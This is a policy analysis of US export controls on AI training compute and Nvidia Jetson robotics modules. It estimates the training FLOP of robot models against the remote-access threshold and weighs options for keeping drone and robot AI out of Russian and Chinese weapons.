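Even if a Chinese factory can make a robot's main chip, developers still have to train the neural network that runs on it, usually in data centres on large processors that US rules restrict. Some people therefore argue that the controls take effect before anyone builds the robot. Whether they do depends on how much computing the training takes. Researchers measure this in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) in a training run.

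### Detectors and walking controllers

Developers rarely publish the training compute of a drone's object detector, but it is easy to estimate. Take the detector from the small-drone example, which does 20 billion operations per image. Training takes about three times as many operations per image as running the network, because the computer also has to work out how to correct each parameter. A standard collection of 118,000 labelled photographs, shown to the network 300 times, gives:

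118,000 × 300 × 60 billion ≈ 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

One RTX 4090 desktop card running at 30% of its peak would finish in about six hours. That card is restricted for China, but one a quarter as fast would take a day. Even the largest vision models have stayed fairly small. Epoch AI finds that the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of compute before 2020, and that standalone vision models have lagged behind since.

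Training a walking controller takes even less compute. In 2021, researchers from ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a four-legged robot to cross rough ground in about 20 minutes, using one workstation GPU that simulated thousands of copies of the robot at once. Even if the GPU ran at peak speed throughout, the training used under 5 × 10^16 FLOP. A humanoid is harder to train, but a full day on an RTX 4090 at peak speed would still be only 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

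Export controls on data-centre chips can do little to prevent training runs this small. A university laboratory could do either one with equipment it already has.

### Robot foundation models

Training runs are much larger for robot foundation models, which developers first train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The vision-language-action models in the laboratory tests are of this kind. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works* that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from such a model. They cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which an adapted foundation model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks.

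The table gives estimates by Epoch AI, with two general-purpose language models at the bottom for comparison.

| Model | Year | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand that turns a block | 2018 | OpenAI | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| RDT-1B | 2024 | Tsinghua University | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| π0.5 | 2025 | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10^22 |
| Helix | 2025 | Figure | 8.8 × 10^22 |
| OpenVLA | 2024 | Stanford and others | 1.1 × 10^23 |
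| GR00T N1 | 2025 | Nvidia | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 2025 | Nvidia | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI reports that the largest robot models use about 1% of the compute of frontier models. That figure is the ratio between two fitted trend lines in August 2025, and the gap between actual models from that year is wider. GR00T N1.5 used about 0.1% of Grok 4's compute, and π0.5 used about 0.01%. The robot trend line is higher than these models partly because it includes a few robots from 2022 that used Google's PaLM, a very large language model, as a planner.

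The gap may have changed since then. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* shows the largest training runs still growing exponentially up to August 2026, but there is no equally careful count of robot models for this year.

Google's Gemini Robotics is missing from the table because Epoch AI could not estimate its compute closely enough. It builds on a general-purpose Gemini model, so by Epoch AI's way of counting, its compute could exceed that of any robot model listed. RDT-1B is the only entry led by a Chinese institution, and Chinese robot companies publish little about their training runs.

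### Inherited and uncounted compute

Most of the compute in the table went into training base models, not into robot training. Epoch AI counts all the compute used to train a base model if its parameters affect the robot's actions. OpenVLA, for example, builds on Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. Meta used 2 trillion tokens, so Llama 2 took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly three-quarters of OpenVLA's total. The robot training took 64 Nvidia A100 processors about two weeks, or around 10^22 FLOP if they ran at 40% of their peak.

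Meta published Llama 2's weights, so the robot researchers could build on the model without supplying that compute themselves, and so could anyone in China. Physical Intelligence and Nvidia have both released weights for finished robot models, which developers in China can also use without repeating the training. In 2025 BIS created a control on exporting model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it has since scrapped. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 170 times GR00T N1.5's total.

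The table also omits the compute that developers use to run simulations and generate training data, because Epoch AI doesn't count it. OpenAI ran the simulation for its 2018 robot hand on 6,144 ordinary processor cores, which are not AI chips. Newer simulators run on graphics processors.

Synthetic video takes more compute. Nvidia trained GR00T N1 partly on clips from its Cosmos video models, the largest of which took an estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 20 times the total for GR00T N1. In its paper on GR00T N1, Nvidia describes turning 88 hours of robot recordings into 827 hours of video, which took 3,600 data-centre processors about a day and a half. If the processors ran at 40% of their peak, generating the video added roughly a fifth to GR00T N1's total.

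Driving models take a lot of compute to train because carmakers have so much data. Suppose a carmaker's fleet sends back 20 million half-minute clips, each with footage from six cameras. At ten images a second per camera and 256 tokens per image, that is about 9 trillion tokens. One training pass over them takes around 4 × 10^23 FLOP for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4 × 10^24 for a model ten times larger. The carmaker also has to run other networks over the clips to sort and label them.

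Developers also use compute for experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of research compute at three AI companies, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Robot companies probably follow the same pattern, so they may need several times as much compute as their published runs used.

### The rule on remote access

The remote-use rule closes much of the route Chinese companies used to rent restricted processors abroad. One example is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with existing restrictions on shipping chips. The rule's text, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson,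 2026), refers specifically to training advanced AI models.

The rule applies to whoever exports or transfers the chips, not to the Chinese company that rents them. It covers only chips above 12 million in total processing performance (TPP) combined. Morrison Foerster explains two details that make the rule harder to avoid.

- The rule still applies after the sale, so a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold a year later may need a licence then.
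- A data centre that was already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue the service.

The rule covers data-centre chips and the computers that contain them, so Jetson modules are outside it.

At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, the peak speed of about 760 Nvidia H100 processors. If training achieves 40% of that peak, a cluster at the threshold does about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day.

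| Training run | FLOP | Time on a cluster at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Drone detector | 2 × 10^18 | 7 seconds |
| π0.5, including its base model | 6.1 × 10^22 | 2.4 days |
| Largest known robot-specific training | 10^23 | 4 days |
| GR00T N1.5, including its base model | 5.8 × 10^23 | 22 days |
| Largest Cosmos video model | 3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |

(A real detector could not use 760 processors at once, so the first row is only a measure of scale.)

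The threshold seems well chosen for stopping a Chinese company from training something like Grok 4 abroad, but it affects almost no published robot training. A company could spend ten times as much compute on experiments as on the final run and still develop a π0.5-sized model from scratch in under a month. Starting from open weights would take even less compute. The 64 processors used to train OpenVLA had a combined TPP of about 320,000, less than 3% of the threshold.

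The rule could still affect some robot companies, because the threshold appears to apply to the total a data centre supplies to all Chinese-headquartered customers. A robot start-up that rents 64 processors could lose them because a large Chinese internet company rents thousands in the same building. The start-up would probably find another data centre, though switching would take some time and money.

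Carmakers work on a larger scale. XPeng said in 2025 that it had a training cluster of 10,000 processors doing 10 million trillion operations a second. If those are 16-bit operations, the cluster is about 13 times the threshold. XPeng built it in China, so it is affected by the rules on selling chips but not by the rule on renting them abroad. A Chinese carmaker that wanted to rent the same amount of computing power in Malaysia would now need its provider to get a US licence.

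Companies that lose access abroad could train on Chinese processors. A few hundred to a few thousand would be enough for most robot models, and Huawei may make 1.5 million this year. However, DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on them shows that the software is a real obstacle.

### Is data or compute the limit?

The companies with the most compute don't use it on robots, although Google and Nvidia could easily afford a robot training run 100 times larger than the published ones. Epoch AI infers that something other than compute holds them back, probably a shortage of robot data and perhaps the robots' hardware. The evidence for a data shortage is weaker than the compute figures because it comes from private correspondence with robotics experts and from public talks. In one talk, the speaker pointed out that some of the largest public robot datasets are far smaller than the text OpenAI used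 for GPT-2 in 2019.

The parts of a robot model that do need large-scale training may already be good enough. FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that small vision-language models already understand instructions and recognise objects well enough for robots, so a new frontier model rarely produces a better robot. The robots that companies use for warehouse picking and delivery mostly do simple jobs, and Rivière and Denain write that purpose-built systems already work well for these.

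Figure has made the largest bet on the other view. The humanoid maker announced in September 2026 that the cloud company Nscale would supply it with up to 100,000 of Nvidia's next-generation processors in Texas, starting in the second half of 2027. Figure says it is now "largely bound by data and compute". If those processors were only as fast as H100s, 100 days of training would use 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times what Helix used. A Chinese competitor renting the same amount abroad would be more than 100 times over the threshold.

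However, the deal is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Nscale is becoming a shareholder in its customer, and Nvidia has invested in both companies (Dina, *Nscale Figure deal*, 2026), so each of them gains if people believe robots need enormous amounts of compute. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026) reports only that Nscale intends to "potentially" deploy the 100,000 chips. The initial $3.5 billion, spread over several years, is about a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

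Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, pooled results from 198 papers and found that robot models improve fairly predictably as developers add data, parameters and compute. But papers that use more of one usually use more of the others, so comparing papers can't easily show which of the three was limiting performance. The start-up Generalist AI trained its GEN-0 model on more than 270,000 hours of robot data and reported a jump in performance above 7 billion parameters. Activant Capital, an investment firm, treats this as the first proof that robot models scale the way language models do, but the evidence comes from the company that sells the model.

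The two views conflict less than they seem to, because training on more data takes more compute. With three cameras, ten images a second and 256 tokens per image, one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over GEN-0's 270,000 hours takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 12 days at the threshold. Figure says its new data project, Index, generates 35 minutes of data every second, which would be 18 million hours in a year. One pass over that much data would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly as much as training GPT-4, and more than two years at the threshold. Most of those images would be nearly identical, though, and keeping only one image a second would shorten the run to about 80 days.

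For now the data view looks right, and the controls on training do little to hold back robots. The controls would start to matter if somebody solved the data problem, as Figure and Generalist AI are spending heavily to do. American companies could then scale up quickly, while Chinese companies would need US licences or enough processors of their own.

Compute could also matter less directly. Michael argues that a sufficiently capable general model could skip the current path by controlling robots itself or by greatly improving how developers train robot models. Anthropic tested its chat models on robots and found that, on a good run, one with no robotics training could slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze. None could control a humanoid without a separate pretrained controller. If this ability keeps improving, the compute that matters for robots would be the compute that trains frontier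 language models, which the November rule targets.

The most useful test would be to train the same robot model with ten times the compute on the same data, then with ten times the data, and try each version in homes it has never seen. If only the extra data helped, the controls on training chips would matter little for several more years. Google or Nvidia could afford this test, and either may have run it privately.

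If Figure trains its next Helix on more than 10^25 FLOP in 2028 and the robot handles unfamiliar kitchens much better, that would be strong evidence for the compute view. If Figure uses most of its processors for something else, the view would lose its best example. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research compute when they listed on the stock market, and similar disclosures from robot companies would show how close they are to the threshold. It would also be informative if a Chinese robot maker's data centre applied for a licence before 17 February, or if none did.

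## What this means for export controls aimed at weapons

Controls on training do little to hold back robot and drone AI, so a government that wants to keep such AI out of weapons has to restrict the machines' chips, the people who trade those chips, the factories that make them, or other parts such as motors. Russian drones carry Nvidia's Jetson modules despite the near-total ban on sales to Russia. A new chip rule could therefore help mainly by closing off supply through third countries, above all China, where an ordinary company can still buy the modules without a licence.

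### The reported plan to restrict Jetson

As of 30 November 2026, US officials were considering tighter export rules for Jetson but had not decided which models to cover, or whether to cover any, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). The article mentions the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin as candidates, and its remarks on Chinese alternatives imply that China is the target.

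EconoTimes names no official, agency or document and credits no other news outlet, so readers can't trace the story's source. The story deserves little weight until the government or a second outlet with its own sources confirms it. Other reporting on new controls concerns bigger chips. The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reports that Congress may add measures on Nvidia's advanced AI chips to its annual defence bill, and that White House officials gave feedback on them in late October.

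The Senate hearing of 3 December offers no clear confirmation either. The official notice, the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, does not mention Jetson and lists Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as the only witness. In his opening statement, reproduced in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complained about smuggled data-centre chips, intermediaries in third countries and remote access, but did not mention robots or drones.

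Political pressure still makes a Jetson rule more likely than it was a few months ago. Congress is investigating how Nvidia chips reached China, including through the Singapore company Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, promised tighter controls if chips had reached China (Bloomberg, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that four days later Huang told the committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". It also reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department includes BIS, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senators could ask him whether the Jetson plan exists.

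### The positions

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, has pressed Nvidia hardest over the drones. In August, after reports of the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, she called on Huang to testify about how Nvidia monitors where its products go, and asked Congress to pass bipartisan bills on sensitive technology. IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026) notes that her statement did not identify the computers or explain how they reached Russia. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence asked for stronger sanctions when it announced that the S-71M missile contained a Jetson. Neither request included a specific rule for Jetson.

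Nvidia says in its defence that these are cheap civilian goods, widely available from resellers, and that it cannot track each one after a sale. Huang made a similar case about data-centre chips. CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports his position that Nvidia did not knowingly sell to companies that diverted advanced chips to China. At the hearing he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia is mostly right that it cannot track a $249 kit after a sale, but it could record which distributor first received each module, which is much easier than finding the current owner.

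Huang also argues that bans strengthen Chinese rivals. In remarks prepared for a closed House interview on 1 December, he said that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market to grow in, and compared this to losing the lead in 5G phone networks. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in July: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, wants Congress to tighten the controls before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026).

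The weak point in Huang's argument is that Beijing already protects Chinese chipmakers. The same EconoTimes article reports that Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the H200 data-centre chips its US licences covered. Permitted H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to late July. If China limits its own purchases, US permission to sell there does less to keep Huawei small.

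The argument is stronger for robot chips. China can make small edge chips far more easily than data-centre processors, and robot makers stay with Nvidia largely because rewriting their software is expensive. A ban would force them all to switch at once, and many would probably not return to Nvidia. But the November foundry rule has stalled many of the Chinese chips that would replace Jetson, so for a year or two a ban might hold back robot makers more than it helped Chinese chip suppliers.

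### Lower limits or a named list

Chips not meant for data centres are exempt if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, and BIS could lower that limit. The table shows how far it would have to fall to cover each product. The TPP figures count dense operations, without the doubling for skipped zeros.

| Product | Approximate TPP | 4,800 divided by that TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson T5000 | 4,140 | 1.2 |
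| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 1,100 | 4 |
| Nvidia RTX 4060, a gaming card launched at $299 | 970 | 5 |
| Jetson Orin NX, faster mode | 628 | 8 |
| Laptop with a 40 TOPS AI processor | 320 | 15 |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 160 | 30 |
| Original Jetson Nano (2019) | 8 | 600 |

A performance limit low enough to cover the Orin NX, the module in the Russian missile, would also cover an ordinary gaming card. One low enough to cover the Orin Nano would also cover new laptops and the better phones, and one low enough to cover the original Jetson Nano would cover almost every smartphone on sale. BIS could exempt consumer goods, but then a drone maker could take the processor from a phone board. Skydio's X10 drone already uses a Qualcomm processor alongside its Jetson.

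A named list avoids most of this. BIS could add the Jetson models to the control list, or send Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the tool it used to stop TSMC's shipments in 2024. A letter could take effect within days. Such a list is easy to get around, though, because companies sell the same silicon in several forms. The original Jetson Nano uses essentially the same chip as the first Nintendo Switch, so a ban on the module would still leave the chip on sale inside the console.

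Either version would stop Nvidia and its distributors from openly supplying Chinese companies that build computers around Jetson. Investigators found a computer from one of these companies, the Leetop A203, inside the Russian V2U drone. If these companies lost their supply of new modules, Russia would lose a convenient source, but it could still buy existing stock and second-hand boards, or order through the many other countries where the modules would remain legal.

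The larger problem with banning Jetson modules is that weapons need them less than civilian robots do. An object detector on a small drone needs a chip rated at about 2 TOPS, and Rockchip's RK3588 offers 6. A Chinese laboratory teaching a humanoid to fold laundry needs a much faster module, with the memory and software that come with it. So a ban would most hurt university researchers and makers of household robots, while a Russian drone factory would spend a few months moving its software to another board.

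If BIS wrote the limit broadly enough to cover car computers, Nvidia would lose sales, and so might Chinese carmakers that had hoped to replace their stalled driving chips with Nvidia's. The rule could also complicate Nvidia's own showcase robot. If Unitree installs the Thor module in China, Nvidia would need a licence for it even when the robot is meant for Stanford.

### Stricter end-use rules

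The military end-user rule already requires a licence when a seller knows that a Jetson classified under one of the covered codes is going to a Chinese military laboratory. BIS could extend the rule to EAR99 goods, which would end the uncertainty over kits classified as EAR99. It could also add more buyers to the Entity List. BIS has suspended its rule on listed companies' subsidiaries until 10 January 2027. If it lets the suspension end then, a listed drone maker will find it harder to order through a subsidiary.

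These changes would burden civilian users very little, since an honest warehouse company would have nothing new to prove. They would also keep few chips out of weapons. End-use rules work on buyers who place large orders under their own names, such as a defence institute equipping a fleet of robot dogs, but not on a trader who orders ten kits for "education" and resells them. Adding such traders to the list achieves little, because most of Russia's Nvidia suppliers made only one sale.

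Listing Unitree, whose robots have drilled beside Chinese soldiers, would be the boldest step. It would cut the company off from Nvidia modules and other American parts, including those for its civilian robots. It would also affect American universities, which could no longer freely send spare parts or some software to the company that made most of their research robots. The robots used in military drills could still run on Chinese processors, because walking needs so little computing.

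### Duties on distributors and resellers

Nvidia announced an expanded compliance programme on 30 November, three days before Huang's testimony. Cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia processors will have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets a customer verify the identity and location of its chips for BIS audits. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors so far. Nvidia will keep checking customer sites after delivery, apply the remote-access rule worldwide, and hire a chief compliance officer. A new vice-president will lead a national security team.

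These measures suit a processor that sits in a rack and stays connected to a network. Inspectors can visit a data centre, but they can't check every hobby shop, and a module in a drone may never go online. Modules are also easier to smuggle. An eight-processor server weighs more than 100 kg, whereas a Jetson Orin NX module measures about 7 by 4.5 cm. In boxes of 10 by 7 by 2 cm, about 285 modules would fit in a 40-litre cabin bag.

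Checking customers also adds proportionally much more to the cost of cheap goods. If one buyer check takes an hour of staff time at $50, it adds about 0.2% to the price of a $30,000 data-centre processor and 20% to the price of a $249 kit. Even sellers of expensive servers find the checks a burden. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of the reseller International Computer Concepts supports the aim but says that honest customers in Malaysia, who had already passed screening, now face "an entirely new layer of compliance".

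BIS could limit the burden by requiring checks only on large orders, say 25 modules or more. But a weapons maker that needed 1,000 could have 50 small companies order 20 each. That would take more work and increase the risk of someone exposing the scheme, but it would not be much of a barrier.

Keeping sales records would cost less than checking buyers. A rule could require Nvidia and its main distributors to log each module's serial number and the first business that bought it, and to answer investigators within a few days. This would add pennies to a sale if the distributor already scans boxes for warranty purposes, and hobbyists could still buy modules without showing identification. When Ukraine recovered a module, BIS could find the company that first bought it and ask where it went next. The War & Sanctions portal now requests that information from the public for each part.

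Online activation would be stricter. Nvidia could lock each module's AI software until the owner registered it, and reject registrations from Russia. But a foreign trader could register the modules before shipping them to Russia, and skilled engineers might bypass the lock. Farms, ships and mines without internet access would have to activate each machine elsewhere first, and some buyers would dislike a robot that its maker could switch off.

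### Tighter equipment controls

Supporters of stricter controls often argue that controls on chipmaking equipment stay effective longer than controls on chips, because a machine that prints chips weighs many tonnes and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. Amodei supports controls on both. Limiting access to the older deep-ultraviolet machines that SMIC uses at 7 nm could slow the growth of Chinese production and keep it behind Taiwan's for years.

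Weapons take up almost none of that capacity. Under the earlier assumptions of a 150 mm² chip and half the chips on each wafer working, 100,000 drones a year would need 480 wafers, about 17 hours of SMIC's output even at the lowest estimate. If equipment controls cut China's 7 nm production by 90%, the drones would still need only about a week of the remaining output. The Chinese government can put military orders first, so the cut would reduce supplies for data centres, phones and cars long before it affected the army.

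Equipment controls also would not affect a 28 nm detector chip unless they covered mature-node tools, which would be costly for toolmakers. China provided more than a third of sales at ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in 2024. If Chinese factories failed to keep up production, a ban on mature-node tools would also leave Western carmakers short of cheap parts, as the Nexperia dispute did. There are better reasons for equipment controls than limiting drones, such as slowing China's training of large models.

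### Parts other than chips

Export controls could also target goods other than chips that weapons makers need. The Common High Priority List for Russia already includes cameras, bearings and machine tools. These goods sometimes offer more leverage than chips, as suggested by the much larger mark-up Russia pays on Chinese machine tools than on chips. Machine tools are heavy, and few companies make good ones. They also need spare parts, so a ban can keep hurting the buyer after the sale.

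China has most of the leverage over robots and small drones because it makes most of their motor controllers, batteries and laser scanners. If the United States restricted exports of these parts, few buyers would be affected. China has restricted exports of some drones since 2023, and its Commerce Ministry and customs agency extended export restrictions to robots on 30 November 2026.

From 29 December, China will require exporters to get a Commerce Ministry licence for large legged and wheeled robots, integrated joints (a motor and other parts in one unit), and a range of robot software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) gives the weight limits as 65 to 80 kg, but relies on reports by CNBC and Ars Technica, not on the full Chinese list. Beijing calls the goods dual-use, meaning that foreign armies could use them too. Unitree's shares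 fell after the announcement. Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026) quotes the Georgetown analyst Jacob Feldgoise as saying that "robotics is no exception".

The weight limits don't cover most of the robots Unitree sells. Its small R1 humanoid is far below them, and its industrial robot dog, the B2, weighs about 60 kg, so an army abroad could apparently still buy one. The H2 humanoid, the body of Nvidia's showcase robot, weighs about 70 kg, so whether the limits cover it depends on their exact wording.

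The controls on joints and software could matter more than those on whole robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. lists Tesla's Optimus among the robots whose supply chains they affect. A company that loses its supplier of joints has to find or build replacements that fit its own design. China can speed up or slow down licence approvals as relations change, as it did with rare-earth magnets. Foreign robot makers can't plan around that, even if China never refuses an application.

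China's controls could fail too. Japanese and European companies also make motors and gearboxes, though usually at higher prices, and strict Chinese licensing would give investors a reason to fund more such companies. Chinese exporters would then lose customers to these rivals, just as Huang argues that US chip controls push Nvidia's customers to Huawei.

#### The US limits on foreign robots

The American robot measure of July 2026 restricts imports into the United States rather than exports. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most devices that contain a radio before companies can sell them there. On 28 July it added foreign-made advanced robots and power inverters to its Covered List, which in principle bars new models from getting that authorisation. Unitree told investors that its existing main products remain authorised, according to *China’s Unitree Robotics flags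 risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

*US moves to curb Chinese humanoid robots* (Li, 2026) attributes the restrictions to worries about national security and data privacy. An import limit is a sensible response to them, because a robot with cameras in an American factory could send pictures abroad, and its maker might be able to disable it. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that Beijing accused the United States of protectionism. The accusation is probably partly true too, since American robot makers gain from the rule.

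The import limit does nothing to control weapons. Unitree can still buy the same Jetson modules and sell its new robots outside the United States, including to the Chinese army. It will probably lose some American revenue, and *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese companies still assessing the damage.

American robot makers may face pressure from both governments. If Chinese joints account for 40% of a robot's hardware cost, the low estimate for a humanoid, its domestic share can't exceed 60%, but a new model assembled in the United States in 2028 will need more than 65%. The American rule therefore gives companies a reason to avoid Chinese joints just as China makes them harder to get, and for a few years there may not be enough joints made elsewhere.

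### What a control on a cheap module can achieve

A control can aim to keep a part out of weapons altogether, delay its arrival, make it more expensive, or create evidence for prosecuting those who supply it. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each measure serves those aims, for weapons only.

| Measure | Denial | Delay | Higher cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson limits for China | no | some months | yes | some |
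| Stricter end-use rules | large open orders only | little | a little | yes |
| Serial-number records | no | no | a little | the most |
| Tighter equipment controls | no | years for new chip generations, little for detectors | for Chinese chips | little |
| Limits on machine tools for Russia | in part | yes | the most | some |
| US limits on robot imports | no | no | no | no |

Export controls can't deny a country a module small enough to carry in a pocket. Russia is already under a near-total ban, yet Ukraine found a Jetson in a Russian S-71M missile and announced the find at most 17 months after the module was made. No rule for China is likely to be stricter than the ban Russia got around.

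The same dates suggest that the ban delayed the module by a year at most. A delay matters more when the newest part offers a real military advantage. None of the published finds contains a Thor, which Nvidia began selling in 2025. Controls may be delaying the newest modules, but it is equally possible that Russian engineers see no need for a Thor, because an Orin already does more than a detector requires.

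Raising the price of AI kits would also do little to hinder a military like Russia's. Ten thousand $249 kits cost about $2.5 million, and at four times the price they would cost $10 million. If a Geran drone costs $35,000, the added $7.5 million would buy about 210 of them, fewer than Russia has launched in a single night. A higher price might matter to a small armed group, or to an army that wanted an AI computer in each of a million cheap drones. It would also matter to students, who buy the kits without military funding.

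The most realistic remaining aim is to collect evidence for prosecutions, which needs no ban on civilian sales. Wilful violations of US export law carry up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors have to show that a particular person knew where the goods were going. A serial-number record would give them a place to start, although it might lead only to a trader in a country that will not cooperate. EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026) cites Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, on the growing pressure on the Commerce Department to enforce the rules it already has. The missile is an obvious first case because Ukrainian intelligence has published the module's markings. Nvidia could check whether they match a shipment in its records and, if so, give BIS the buyer's name.
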